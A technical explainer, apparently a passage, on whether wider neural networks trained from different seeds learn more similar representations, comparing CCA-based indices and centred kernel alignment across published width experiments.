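# Do wider neural networks learn more similar representations? How the answer depends on the similarity measure

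## Width, random seeds and the comparison of representations

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list, with one number for each of its neurons. A neuron's output for a given input is its activation, and a layer's activations across many inputs make up its representation of those inputs. The width of a layer, p, is the number of neurons in it. In the convolutional networks that classify images, a "neuron" usually means a channel, which is one filter that the network applies at every position in the image. Several groups have reported that when they widen a network and keep the rest of its design the same, separately trained copies learn more similar representations. Whether this is true depends a good deal on how one measures similarity.

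The copies differ because training begins from random weights. A random number generator produces these weights from a starting number called the seed. Training the same design on the same data with a new seed produces a different network that usually performs about as well. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different initializations and found accuracies from 58.65% to 58.84% on held-out photographs. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) assumes that a new seed is the smallest change anyone can make to a model, and that cross-seed similarity (similarity between networks that differ only in their seed) therefore limits how much similarity to expect after larger changes.

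Researchers who study the mechanisms inside neural networks usually work on one trained network at a time. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats networks of the same design trained from other seeds as the simplest population to which such a finding might extend. If widening a network really does make its representations more similar across seeds, a finding about one wide network is more likely to hold for another trained from a different seed. A rise in the similarity score without that change in the representations would give no such assurance.

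### Why neurons do not match one to one

Comparing neuron 17 of one network with neuron 17 of another doesn't work, because the numbering is arbitrary. If two neurons in a layer swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings, and nothing in training favours one over another. In the experiments in *Measured or Real?* (2026) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, features with the same number in two networks trained from different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.005. After the best rotation of one network's features onto the other's, the average was 0.902.

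Li and colleagues instead matched each neuron in one network with the most correlated neuron in the other. In the first layer, these correlations ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so some neurons had an almost perfect counterpart and others had no close one. When no two neurons were allowed to share a partner, the poor matches often became much worse. They guess that this happens because networks use different numbers of neurons for the same job. For example, if one network represents human faces with six filters and the other with five, the sixth filter is left with an almost unrelated partner.

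Results for language models are similar. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small. For each neuron, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in another copy and subtracted its highest correlation in a randomly mixed version of the same layer. At the last checkpoint they examined, this difference exceeded 0.5 for 5.71% of neurons and 0.4 for 11.33%.

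Networks can have much in common even when their individual neurons don't match, because groups of neurons can still agree. Li and colleagues found groups in different networks that spanned similar low-dimensional spaces, although the individual neurons differed. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, demonstrates this more practically with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a dictionary of features. An autoencoder fitted to one seed reconstructed another seed's activations worse than a constant guess. After McCann rotated the second seed's activations, the same autoencoder did nearly as well as one trained on that seed. The models were small, with at most 70 million parameters, and McCann leaves open the test on models above 10 billion.

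### The activation matrix

To compare whole layers from two networks, we give both networks the same n inputs and record each layer's activations in a matrix. The first network's activation matrix X has n rows and p columns, where row i holds the layer's response to input i and column j holds neuron j's activations across all the inputs. The second network's matrix Y has rows for the same inputs in the same order, but may have a different number of columns.

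Convolutional layers need a convention for arranging activations in a matrix, since each channel has a value at every position in the image. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, describe flattening, which makes each channel-and-position pair a separate column. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, averaged each channel over positions, and Li and colleagues treated each position as a separate sample. Flattening multiplies the number of columns (p) and Li's method multiplies the number of rows (n), so the ratio of p to n can differ greatly between two analyses of the same layer.

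Most methods then centre the matrix by subtracting each column's mean, so that a neuron's average activity does not affect the comparison. X and Y below are centred.

It helps to picture each input as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The n points form a cloud, and the cloud is usually much longer in some directions than in others. The principal components are the directions of greatest length, ranked, each at right angles to the ones before it. The singular value decomposition finds them by factoring the matrix:

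X = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are the principal components, which are directions in activation space. Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. The variance of the cloud along component i is σᵢ²/(n − 1), so its share of the total variance is σᵢ² divided by the sum of the squared singular values. The first few components are the high-variance directions. Each column of U contains the inputs' coordinates along one component, one entry per input, with the column scaled to length 1.

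The Gram matrix, XXᵀ, is n × n, and its entry (i, j) is the inner product of the activations for inputs i and j. Substituting the decomposition gives XXᵀ = U Σ² Uᵀ. Because V drops out, the Gram matrix shows how the inputs lie relative to one another but not which neurons carry the pattern. The squared distance between inputs i and j is entry (i, i) plus entry (j, j) minus twice entry (i, j). The matrix's size does not depend on p, so one can compare the Gram matrices of a layer of 64 neurons and a layer of 1,024 entry by entry.

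### Which differences should not count

A similarity index is any formula s(X, Y) that gives one number for how alike two representations, X and Y, are. Klabunde and colleagues call s invariant to a group of transformations if applying any member of the group to X and any member to Y leaves s(X, Y) unchanged. The choice of index therefore determines which differences between networks are ignored.

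Suppose a layer has two neurons and the test set has four inputs. The first neuron's activations are 2, 2, −2, −2 and the second's are 1, −1, 1, −1. If we plot each input by its two activations, the four points form the corners of a rectangle four units wide and two high, and the first neuron accounts for 80% of the variance.

| Change to the layer | First input becomes | Shape of the four points | Variance on first component |
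|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 4 by 2 rectangle | 80% |
| Swap the neurons | (1, 2) | same rectangle, upright | 80% |
| Rotate by 45° | (2.12, −0.71) | same rectangle, tilted | 80% |
| Multiply both neurons by 3 | (6, 3) | 12 by 6 rectangle | 80% |
| Halve the first neuron only | (1, 1) | 2 by 2 square | 50% |

Swapping neurons is a permutation, and permutations are orthogonal transformations, as are rotations and reflections. An orthogonal transformation replaces X with XQ, where QQᵀ is the identity, so the Gram matrix is unchanged: XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The 45° rotation changes both neurons' activations and takes their correlation from 0 to −0.6, but the distances between the inputs' representations stay the same.

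Because neurons are numbered arbitrarily, every index for comparing representations must be invariant to permutation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that it should also be invariant to rotation. If the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, training on rotated activations gives the same spread of outcomes as training on the originals. However, Klabunde and colleagues point to word embeddings whose axes already carry a meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", which rotation would destroy. In GPT-2, Nandan and colleagues found 5.71% after subtracting the baseline set by a random mixture of the layer. This suggests that a minority of neurons favour particular directions, which a rotation-invariant index cannot detect.

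Few dispute that a similarity index should be invariant to uniform rescaling, where every activation grows by the same factor. Whether it should also be invariant to rescaling each neuron by its own factor is harder to decide. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their summed input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling such a neuron's output and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's answers unchanged, and McCann counts this among the symmetries of the small transformer he studied. This symmetry seems to favor the invariance, but as Kornblith and colleagues note, an index invariant to both rotation and neuron-by-neuron rescaling is invariant to every invertible linear map, because any such map breaks down into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation.

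An invertible linear map replaces X with XA, where A is any p by p matrix that has an inverse. Every change in the table is a map of this kind, including the one in the last row, where the rectangle became a square and the gap between the two components vanished. The argument for ignoring such changes is that the next layer can undo them. That layer begins by multiplying X by a weight matrix W, and if X becomes XA and W becomes A⁻¹W, the product stays the same, and so does the network's output.

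Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to these maps even if the finished function is not. In linear models, gradient descent learns first along the directions of greatest variance, and the scale of those directions affects the solution it reaches. They also argue that scale is consistent between seeds. Networks from different initializations develop similar large principal components, so an index that ignores scale discards something the networks share.

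Their remaining objection is mathematical and concerns width. Suppose two layers are so wide that the columns of each activation matrix span the full n-dimensional space, where n is the number of inputs. Then some invertible linear transformation turns one matrix into the other exactly, and an index invariant to such transformations must give both the same score against any third representation. For example, if two layers of 2,000 neurons are tested on 1,000 images and the columns of each matrix span all 1,000 dimensions, the score does not depend on what either layer has learned.

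### From a rising score to convergence

Studies of width follow a standard procedure. Researchers fix a task and an architecture, train several networks at each width from different seeds, and compute a similarity index for the same layer in every pair of networks of equal width. They then plot the average score against p. Morcos and colleagues used five seeds in each group, which gives ten pairs, and Kornblith and colleagues used ten, which gives forty-five. The pairs are not independent, because each network appears in several. The average rises with p, and the researchers conclude that wider networks converge on more similar representations. Morcos and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2018, and Kornblith and colleagues reached it in 2019 with a different index. However, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found groups of layers in wide networks that differed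 sharply from seed to seed.

Getting from the curve to the conclusion takes three premises:

1. The index responds to what matters in a representation.
2. Its values are comparable across widths.
3. The rise reflects the representation as a whole and not a small part of it.

The premise about what matters is the hardest to define. An index invariant to invertible linear maps scores the rectangle and the square above as identical, while one built on the Gram matrix can distinguish them. Which index is right depends on whether the spread of variance is part of what the network has learned or an accident of how the network stores it. Kornblith and colleagues concede that the problem is ill-defined for this reason. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) ends with the same difficulty. Its experiments found less similarity between seeds than people had expected, which could mean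 either that the networks had learned different things or that the measure was poor. A high score is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that the networks had learned similar things or that the measure was poor.

Scores can be compared across widths only if a score of 0.6 means the same at 64 neurons as at 1,024. It may not, because experimenters usually hold the number of inputs, n, fixed while increasing the width, p, so p/n rises. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated representations score above zero on several common indices, and that this chance score rises with width when n is fixed. Part of a rise in similarity with width could therefore appear even between networks with nothing in common. The size of that part depends on the index and on n, so the finding alone does not explain away any particular rise.

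Even if the scores are perfectly comparable, a higher score may not mean that the whole representation is more similar. An index reduces a wide layer's many principal components to one value. If it gives more weight to directions with more variance, close agreement on a few of them can bring the score most of the way to its maximum, even if the other directions differ. Kornblith and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks trained from different seeds and found that they agreed mainly in the largest components. In the layer just before the output, which had 64 neurons, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. If a rising score came from directions like these, the convergence would be real, but the remaining fifty or so dimensions could still differ between seeds.

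## Canonical correlation measures and the 2018 finding on width

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues reported that wider networks converge on more similar representations. They measured similarity with a variant of canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Harold Hotelling published CCA in 1936 as a way to relate two sets of measurements. Researchers now use several summaries of its output as similarity indices. These summaries differ in how much weight they give each direction in activation space, which matters for the width result.

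### How CCA compares two layers

CCA compares two layers using weighted sums of their neurons' activations. A set of weights w for the first layer gives the weighted sum Xw, which has one value per input, and a set of weights v for the other layer gives Yv in the same way. CCA finds the w and v that maximize the correlation between Xw and Yv, and this maximum is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. It then repeats the search for further pairs, but each new Xw must be uncorrelated with every earlier one, and likewise for Yv. This continues until the narrower layer has no dimensions left. A layer of 64 neurons and a layer of 100 therefore yield 64 canonical correlations, each between 0 and 1 and none larger than the one before.

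Let Q_X be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same space as the columns of X, and let Q_Y be the same for Y. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, so no search is needed. One valid choice for Q_X is U from the decomposition X = UΣVᵀ. The Gram matrix discards only V, but CCA also discards Σ, and therefore the variances.

The rectangle layer from the earlier example had two neurons, with activations 2, 2, −2, −2 and 1, −1, 1, −1. Suppose a layer in another network has two neurons with activations 1, 1, −1, −1 and 1.4, −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 on the same four inputs. Both layers contain a pattern that is high on the first two inputs and low on the last two, so ρ₁ = 1, even though the pattern is twice as large in the first layer. The remaining two neurons have a correlation of 0.6, and mixing neurons within each layer cannot improve it, so ρ₂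 = 0.6.

### Four ways to get one number

The simplest summary is the mean of the canonical correlations, which is 0.80 here. One can also average their squares, which gives 0.68 and makes weak correlations count for less. Kornblith and colleagues write the mean squared correlation in a form that makes its weighting plain:

R²_CCA = (1/p₁) Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩²

Here p₁ is the width of the narrower layer, and uᵢ and u′ⱼ are the columns of U for the two layers, one for each principal component. The sum weights every pair of components equally, so agreement on the sixtieth component counts as much as agreement on the first.

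Morcos and colleagues argue that a plain mean of the canonical correlations underestimates how much two neural networks share, because it includes noise as well as signal. They compared layers partway through training with the same layers at the end, and found that many of the correlations were still changing long after accuracy had leveled off. The 100 directions that had converged earliest remained stable for the rest of training, while the 100 least converged kept changing. They call the stable directions signal and the changing ones noise.

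One remedy is to drop the low-variance components before running CCA. *SVCCA* (2017) introduced this method, singular vector CCA, and its recommended threshold keeps enough principal components of each layer to explain 0.99 of the variance. CCA then runs on the remaining components, and the score is usually the mean correlation. Every component inside the threshold counts in full, however close it is to the cutoff, and the rest are ignored. In the example, a threshold of 0.99 keeps both components of both layers, and the score stays at 0.80. At a threshold of 0.80, the rectangle layer keeps only its larger component, which the other layer matches perfectly, and the score rises to 1.

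Morcos and colleagues proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which keeps every direction but weights it by how much of the layer's activity it accounts for:

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th pattern Xw found by CCA, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the column of activations for neuron j. For the rectangle layer the weights are 4 and 2, so PWCCA is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.6)/6, or about 0.87. To test the method, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of artificial layers with 200 neurons and 2,000 data points. Each pair shared between 20 and 199 dimensions, and the rest were weak noise. As the number of shared dimensions decreased, the plain mean fell well below the true degree of sharing, while PWCCA stayed nearly level and SVCCA was between the two.

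| Summary | Score in the example | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.80 | The variance along every direction |
| Mean squared correlation | 0.68 | The variance along every direction |
| SVCCA, threshold 0.99 | 0.80 | Components below the cut, and differences in variance among those above it |
| PWCCA, weights from the rectangle layer | 0.87 | The variance in the other layer |

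PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the two layers, so the score depends on the order of comparison, which is awkward in a similarity index. In the example, taking the weights from the other layer gives both directions equal weight and lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.80. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry in a footnote.

PWCCA also depends on the neuron basis, the axes along which the neurons lie, because its formula uses absolute values. If a pattern hᵢ has inner products of 3 and 4 with two neurons, its weight is 7. If the layer is rotated so that one neuron carries the whole pattern, the weight falls to 5, the length of the vector (3, 4). The weights of other patterns change by other factors, so the weighted average shifts even though the distances between inputs stay the same. PWCCA is the only index in Kornblith and colleagues' comparison that is not invariant to rotation.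 They show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns PWCCA into the R² of a linear regression, the share of X's variance that a linear fit from Y can explain. That version is invariant to rotation but still asymmetric, since predicting X from Y is a different task from predicting Y from X.

### When a layer is as wide as the set of inputs

The width objection in the previous section rests on a theorem that Kornblith and colleagues prove for any similarity index s that is invariant to invertible linear maps. If X and Y are activation matrices with n rows and p columns, p is at least n, and the rows of each matrix are linearly independent, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every representation Z.

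The proof constructs a matrix A that maps X to Y. X is an n × p matrix, so adding p − n rows that are linearly independent and at right angles to the existing ones produces a square, invertible matrix X′. Enlarging Y in the same way gives Y′. If A = X′⁻¹Y′, then X′A = Y′, and the top n rows of this equation give XA = Y. A is invertible because it is a product of invertible matrices. The index gives the same value for X and XA, so it also gives the same value for X and Y. Less formally, a layer with at least as many neurons as there are inputs has enough free weights to move every input to any chosen point.

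Centring the columns removes one dimension, so the limit for centred data is n − 1. If Y's columns span every possible centred pattern, Y can reproduce any pattern X produces, and all the canonical correlations equal 1. On the four inputs of the example, CCA therefore gives any layer with three linearly independent neurons a perfect score against any other layer. PWCCA also gives a score of 1, even though it is not invariant to all these maps, because it is a weighted average of the canonical correlations. SVCCA can give a lower score if the truncation leaves fewer than n − 1 components.

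If a width sweep on 1,000 images widens a layer from 64 to 2,048 neurons and the activations have full rank, mean CCA must equal 1 at every width from 999 up. The curve starts climbing well before that, because even unrelated data become easier to correlate as p approaches n. Flattened convolutional layers reach this limit at smaller widths, because 64 channels on an 8 by 8 grid make 4,096 columns. A rising CCA curve is therefore weak evidence of convergence unless n is far larger than p at every width, or the experimenter compares the same number of columns throughout.

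### The 2018 experiment

Morcos and colleagues tested whether wider networks learn more similar representations because of the lottery ticket hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, large networks train well because they are more likely to contain a small sub-network with lucky initial weights. If so, they reasoned, large networks trained from different seeds should more often contain the same lucky sub-network and end up more alike.

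The networks were image classifiers with eleven convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data. At the default size, the layers had 64, 64, 128, 128, 128, 256, 256, 256, 512, 512 and 512 filters. The sweep multiplied all of these by one of thirteen factors: 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, so the first layer ranged from 16 to 448 filters and the last from 128 to 3,584. At each size, five networks were trained from different seeds, and the PWCCA distance (1 minus PWCCA) was computed between the final convolutional layers of every pair.

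The distance fell from about 0.47 in the narrowest networks to about 0.28 in the widest. Test accuracy rose over the same range, and its correlation with the distance across pairs of networks was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggest that this distance alone might predict test accuracy, since computing it takes only training images. Cosine and Euclidean distance between the activations, which are not invariant to linear maps, did not show the trend.

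In networks with their initial random weights, the distance fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, and it levelled off past roughly 1,000 filters. The decline in the trained networks was 0.19, so most of it appears only after training. This is good evidence against one simple artefact, that the index falls with width regardless of the weights.

### Does a sample of 128 filters make the widths comparable?

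To keep layer size from affecting the score, Morcos and colleagues compared a random subset of 128 filters from the final layer at every width. This subset is the whole layer in the narrowest networks but only one filter in 28 in the widest. They argue that sampling should, if anything, overstate the distance between wide networks, because it leaves out the largest share of their filters. They found that distance falls with width, so correcting the bias would make the trend steeper.

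Later theory supports them on the direction of the bias. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) examines the effect of recording only a few neurons from a large population, a common problem in neuroscience. It models the recorded neurons as random mixtures of the whole population. As the number of neurons falls, the components of the sample's Gram matrix differ more from the population's, and the weaker components mix until they carry almost no information about the originals. This makes similarity scores too low. The paper shows this for CCA restricted to the top ten components and for another index, CKA. It does not study PWCCA, but the same mechanism should lower PWCCA scores too.

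The sample also avoids the forced perfect score described by the theorem. With 128 columns on each side, full rank would force a perfect score only if the comparison used fewer than 130 images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Without the sample, comparing the widest final layers on 3,000 images could have given a distance of zero automatically.

Even with equal column counts, scores at different widths measure different things, because the index compares two complete layers in the narrowest networks but only small samples of two layers in the widest. A sample of 128 filters will capture nearly everything in a wide layer that repeats a few dozen directions across thousands of filters. If the layer uses thousands of directions, the sample will capture mostly the strongest ones.

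The sample also weakens a theoretical argument that Morcos and colleagues give for their result. In the limit of infinite width, the neurons of a network with random weights behave like independent draws from a single probability distribution over functions, called a Gaussian process. They infer that the CCA distance should go to zero as the number of neurons grows. That is plausible for whole layers, which would come to span the same space, but two sets of 128 draws generally span different spaces, however large the layers are. The untrained networks in the experiment fit the theory's assumptions most closely, and their distance levelled off around 0.63.

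PWCCA is a weighted average, and my main worry about the control is that the weights can change with width even when the number of columns does not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten directions have a correlation of 0.9 between seeds and the other 118 have a correlation of 0.4. If the ten carry 30% of the weight, PWCCA is 0.55. If they carry 60% in a wider layer, PWCCA rises to 0.70. The distance falls from 0.45 to 0.30, close to the decline that Morcos and colleagues observed, yet no direction has become more similar between seeds. The unweighted mean is 0.44 in both cases.

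### Width sweeps without the weights

Running unweighted CCA on the same networks would show whether this happened. For separately trained image classifiers, Morcos and colleagues report unweighted CCA and SVCCA only when comparing networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled labels. In that comparison, PWCCA, unweighted CCA and SVCCA showed the same broad pattern, but PWCCA showed an increase in similarity in the last two layers that unweighted CCA did not. The width result also concerns a final layer, so one cannot assume that unweighted CCA would reproduce it. Kornblith and colleagues used only CKA in their width sweep.

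Two sweeps on other kinds of network did use unweighted correlations, and both found that similarity rises with width. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 to match the top part of an image with its bottom part. The experiment varied the hidden layers from 64 to 8,192 units but compared only the outputs, which were fixed at 64 dimensions, so the number of columns stayed constant without any sampling. The mean canonical correlation over five pairs of models increased strongly with the number of hidden units. The experiment did not test whether the widened layers themselves became more similar.

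Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, compared the widened layers directly. They trained networks with four hidden layers of equal width, from 8 to 192 neurons, to solve Poisson's equation for the electric potential around a charge in a square. They used the SVCCA code with its variance thresholds switched off, which made it in effect plain CCA, and summed the correlations instead of averaging them. They then divided a layer's sum across two seeds by its sum against itself to get what they call reproducibility, the fraction of the layer's dimensions that reappear under another seed. At width 20, about 15% of the dimensions in the third and fourth layers did not reappear.

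Reproducibility grew with width. Narrow layers used as many dimensions as they had neurons, but in wide layers the number of dimensions in use levelled off below the width. Magill and colleagues suggest that each layer learns a particular finite-dimensional representation if it is wide enough, and that narrower layers learn some smaller projection of it. On this account, narrow networks differ because those trained from different seeds omit different parts of the representation.

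### Width or accuracy?

In the 2018 experiment the wider networks were also more accurate, so the sweep alone cannot show whether similarity is related to width or to accuracy. The correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and distance does not settle this, because if accuracy rises smoothly with width and distance falls smoothly with it, the two will correlate almost perfectly even if neither affects the other. It would be more informative to correlate accuracy and distance among networks of the same width, or to stop training the wide networks early, at the accuracy the narrow ones reach.

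Some evidence supports accuracy as an explanation. In the shuffled-label experiment, Morcos and colleagues held width constant and trained every network to near-zero training error. Networks that had learned the correct labels, and so could classify new images, were more similar to each other in their later layers than networks that had memorised random labels. In *On Linear Identifiability*, similarity also rose with more training and with more data at a fixed network size. Anything that improves the fit seems to raise the similarity score, and this may include greater width.

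However, good performance does not guarantee similar representations. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design with various learning rates. All had similar training loss and many had similar test accuracy, but the networks fell into five clusters according to learning rate. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier twice with a two-dimensional final representation. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. The truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other.

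Nielsen and colleagues also prove that two models can give almost identical output probabilities even when no linear map comes close to relating their representations. If a model gives "cat" a probability near one for an image, every other class has a probability near zero, so rearranging those classes barely changes the output. In one constructed series of model pairs, the divergence between the outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the mean canonical correlation stayed at about 0.001.

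In their own width sweep, they trained twenty seeds at each width from 16 to 256 on a synthetic task and kept only networks with accuracy above 90%. Wider networks still had more similar representations, as measured by a distance based on covariances instead of canonical correlations. The filter does not equalise accuracy above 90%, and on the six-class task it removed four networks at width 16 and none at width 256, so the wide networks may still have been more accurate on average.

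Width might also act through accuracy. Wider networks would then really be more similar, but only because they solve the task better, and widening a network without improving its accuracy should not increase similarity. Magill and colleagues' results count against this. Their test loss improved only up to width 24 and was somewhat worse beyond it, yet reproducibility kept increasing. However, they studied small networks solving one family of equations, and they suspect that training stopped too early for the widest ones. The CIFAR-10 sweep does not separate width from accuracy in this way.

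## Centred kernel alignment and its width curve

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the width experiment with another index, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Unlike CCA, CKA accounts for how much variance lies along each direction. The similarity they measured also rises with width, and it approaches CKA's maximum of 1 in the widest networks.

### From two Gram matrices to one number

To compute linear CKA, we first multiply the Gram matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ entry by entry and add up the products. The total is large when the two networks agree about which inputs resemble each other. It can also be computed from the neurons:

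Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ(YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

Each entry of YᵀX is the inner product of two neurons' activations, one from each network, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Because the columns are centred, dividing the right-hand side by (n − 1)² gives the sum of squared covariances over all such pairs of neurons. Comparing inputs therefore gives the same total as comparing neurons, without the need to match neurons first.

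In the CCA example, the four inner products between the neurons of the rectangle layer and those of the second two-neuron layer are 8, 0, 0 and 2.4, and their squares add up to 69.76. Multiplying the two layers' 4 × 4 Gram matrices entry by entry and adding up the products also gives 69.76.

This total grows whenever the activations do, so linear CKA divides it by the size of each layer's agreement with itself:

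CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

In the example this is 69.76/(16.49 × 5.66), or about 0.75. The index runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a layer doesn't change the score, because its Gram matrix stays the same, and neither does multiplying all its activations by the same factor, because the factor cancels out. Stretching one direction does change the score. When halving the first neuron's output turned the rectangle into a square, every canonical correlation between the two layers was 1, but their linear CKA is 0.86. Kornblith and colleagues note that linear CKA equals the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier published in 1976.

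### Kernels and their bandwidth

The kernel version replaces the inner product with another measure of how alike two inputs are. If K and L are the matrices of these kernel values for the two layers, and H is the matrix that subtracts row and column means, then

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) HSIC(L, L))

HSIC is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. The CKA formula reduces to linear CKA when the kernel is the inner product.

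The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The RBF kernel equals 1 for two inputs with identical activations and falls towards 0 as their activations move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between the inputs' activations, so rescaling a layer also rescales σ and leaves the CKA score unchanged.

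| Bandwidth, as a fraction of the median distance | Kernel value at a quarter of the median distance | At half the median distance | At the median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.000004 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

With a small bandwidth σ, only close neighbours have kernel values much above zero. The score then depends mostly on whether an input has the same neighbours in both networks, and very little on how distant groups of inputs are arranged. If σ is so small that even neighbours score near zero, each kernel matrix is close to the identity matrix, so CKA approaches 1 for any two networks. A very large bandwidth gives nearly the same score as linear CKA, because the exponential is almost a straight line for small arguments.

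The median rule is a convention. A comment in Google's *Demo code for "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited"* (2019) calls it a heuristic and adds that the researchers did not try other ways to set the bandwidth. The code also includes an example with 100 inputs and ten neurons, where the second layer is the first plus an equal amount of random noise. Linear CKA is 0.56 and RBF CKA, at half the median distance, is 0.65, so scores from the two kernels are not interchangeable. (With unlimited inputs linear CKA would be exactly 0.5. A debiased version gives 0.51, although Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that CKA has no fully unbiased estimator.)

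Studies disagree about how much the bandwidth matters in practice. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) criticises CKA for relying on heuristics that make it behave differently at different scales of data. But *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared model activations with brain activity at eleven RBF kernel sizes and found largely the same ranking of results at every size.

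### Why rotations and not every linear map

Kornblith and colleagues chose an index that ignores rotations but not stretches because they think only stretches affect training. As evidence, they cite the popularity of batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's activations during training. Its benefit would be hard to explain if the scale of activations did not affect learning.

To show that large principal components recur across seeds, they plotted the CIFAR-10 test images along the first two components of an intermediate layer and found a similar arrangement in a network trained from another seed. Distances between inputs depend mainly on these components, and style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting, relies on those distances.

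For example, they trained encoders built on the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. These encoders alternate between attention and feed-forward sublayers, and one operation in each sublayer multiplies every channel by its own learned factor. After this operation, sublayers of the same type resembled one another across seeds when measured with CKA. CCA could not detect this pattern because its scores are the same before and after the multiplication.

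Theory of wide networks also offers some support. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) proves that, in a particular model of trained networks, a layer's activations converge to a fixed set of features, up to a random rotation, as the widths grow. Under that model, the difference between seeds that a similarity index should ignore is exactly a rotation.

The main objection is still that the next layer can undo a stretch. Nielsen and colleagues make this precise for the representation just before the output. If two models give identical output probabilities for every input, and their representations and output weights span the whole space, then one representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other, but not necessarily a rotation. They think a similarity index should ignore exactly the changes that leave the model's probabilities unchanged.

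*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends the difficulty to hidden layers with activations such as ReLU. Duplicating a neuron and dividing its outgoing weight between the copies changes the Gram matrix but not the output, and so does adding a group of neurons whose effects on the next layer cancel. Wider layers allow more such changes, so the range of similarity scores compatible with a single function grows with width. In one case, the upper limit is 1 even when the two networks being compared compute entirely different functions.

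Someone could construct these networks, but training may never produce them. The right invariance seems to depend on the question. A stretch that the next layer undoes should not count as a difference if we are asking whether two networks compute the same thing, but it should if we are asking whether training from two seeds arrives at the same internal geometry. The claim about width is usually about the second question. Intermediate choices are also possible. Kornblith and colleagues show that adding a penalty to CCA, and normalising the result suitably, gives a family of indices that runs from the squared form of CCA (no penalty) to linear CKA (an unlimited penalty).

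### The 2019 width sweep

The networks in the sweep had eight convolutional layers, all with the same number of channels, followed by average pooling and the output layer. Kornblith and colleagues plotted widths on an axis marked from 4 to 4,096 channels. They compared ten CIFAR-10 networks from different initializations and computed linear CKA on the 10,000-image test set. For each convolutional layer, they plotted how similar networks of each width were to one another and to the widest networks.

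CKA approached 1 as width increased, levelling off at fewer channels in early layers than in later ones. Networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the 4,096-channel networks. The results appear only as curves, on a scale from 0.5 to 1.

Kornblith and colleagues present this result as agreeing with that of Morcos and colleagues. Their experiment is stronger in some ways, because it covers every convolutional layer instead of only the last and compares whole layers instead of samples of 128 filters. However, they report average accuracies for their other convolutional designs but not for these networks, so their sweep cannot separate the effect of width from that of accuracy any better than the 2018 experiment could.

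The width curves also use only the linear kernel. Kornblith and colleagues report that RBF and linear CKA gave "similar results across most experiments", but they do not show an RBF curve for width. An RBF kernel with a large bandwidth is unlikely to reverse the trend, since it gives nearly the same score as the linear kernel. Agreement is less certain at small bandwidths, because the index then measures something different.

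### How many columns did each layer have?

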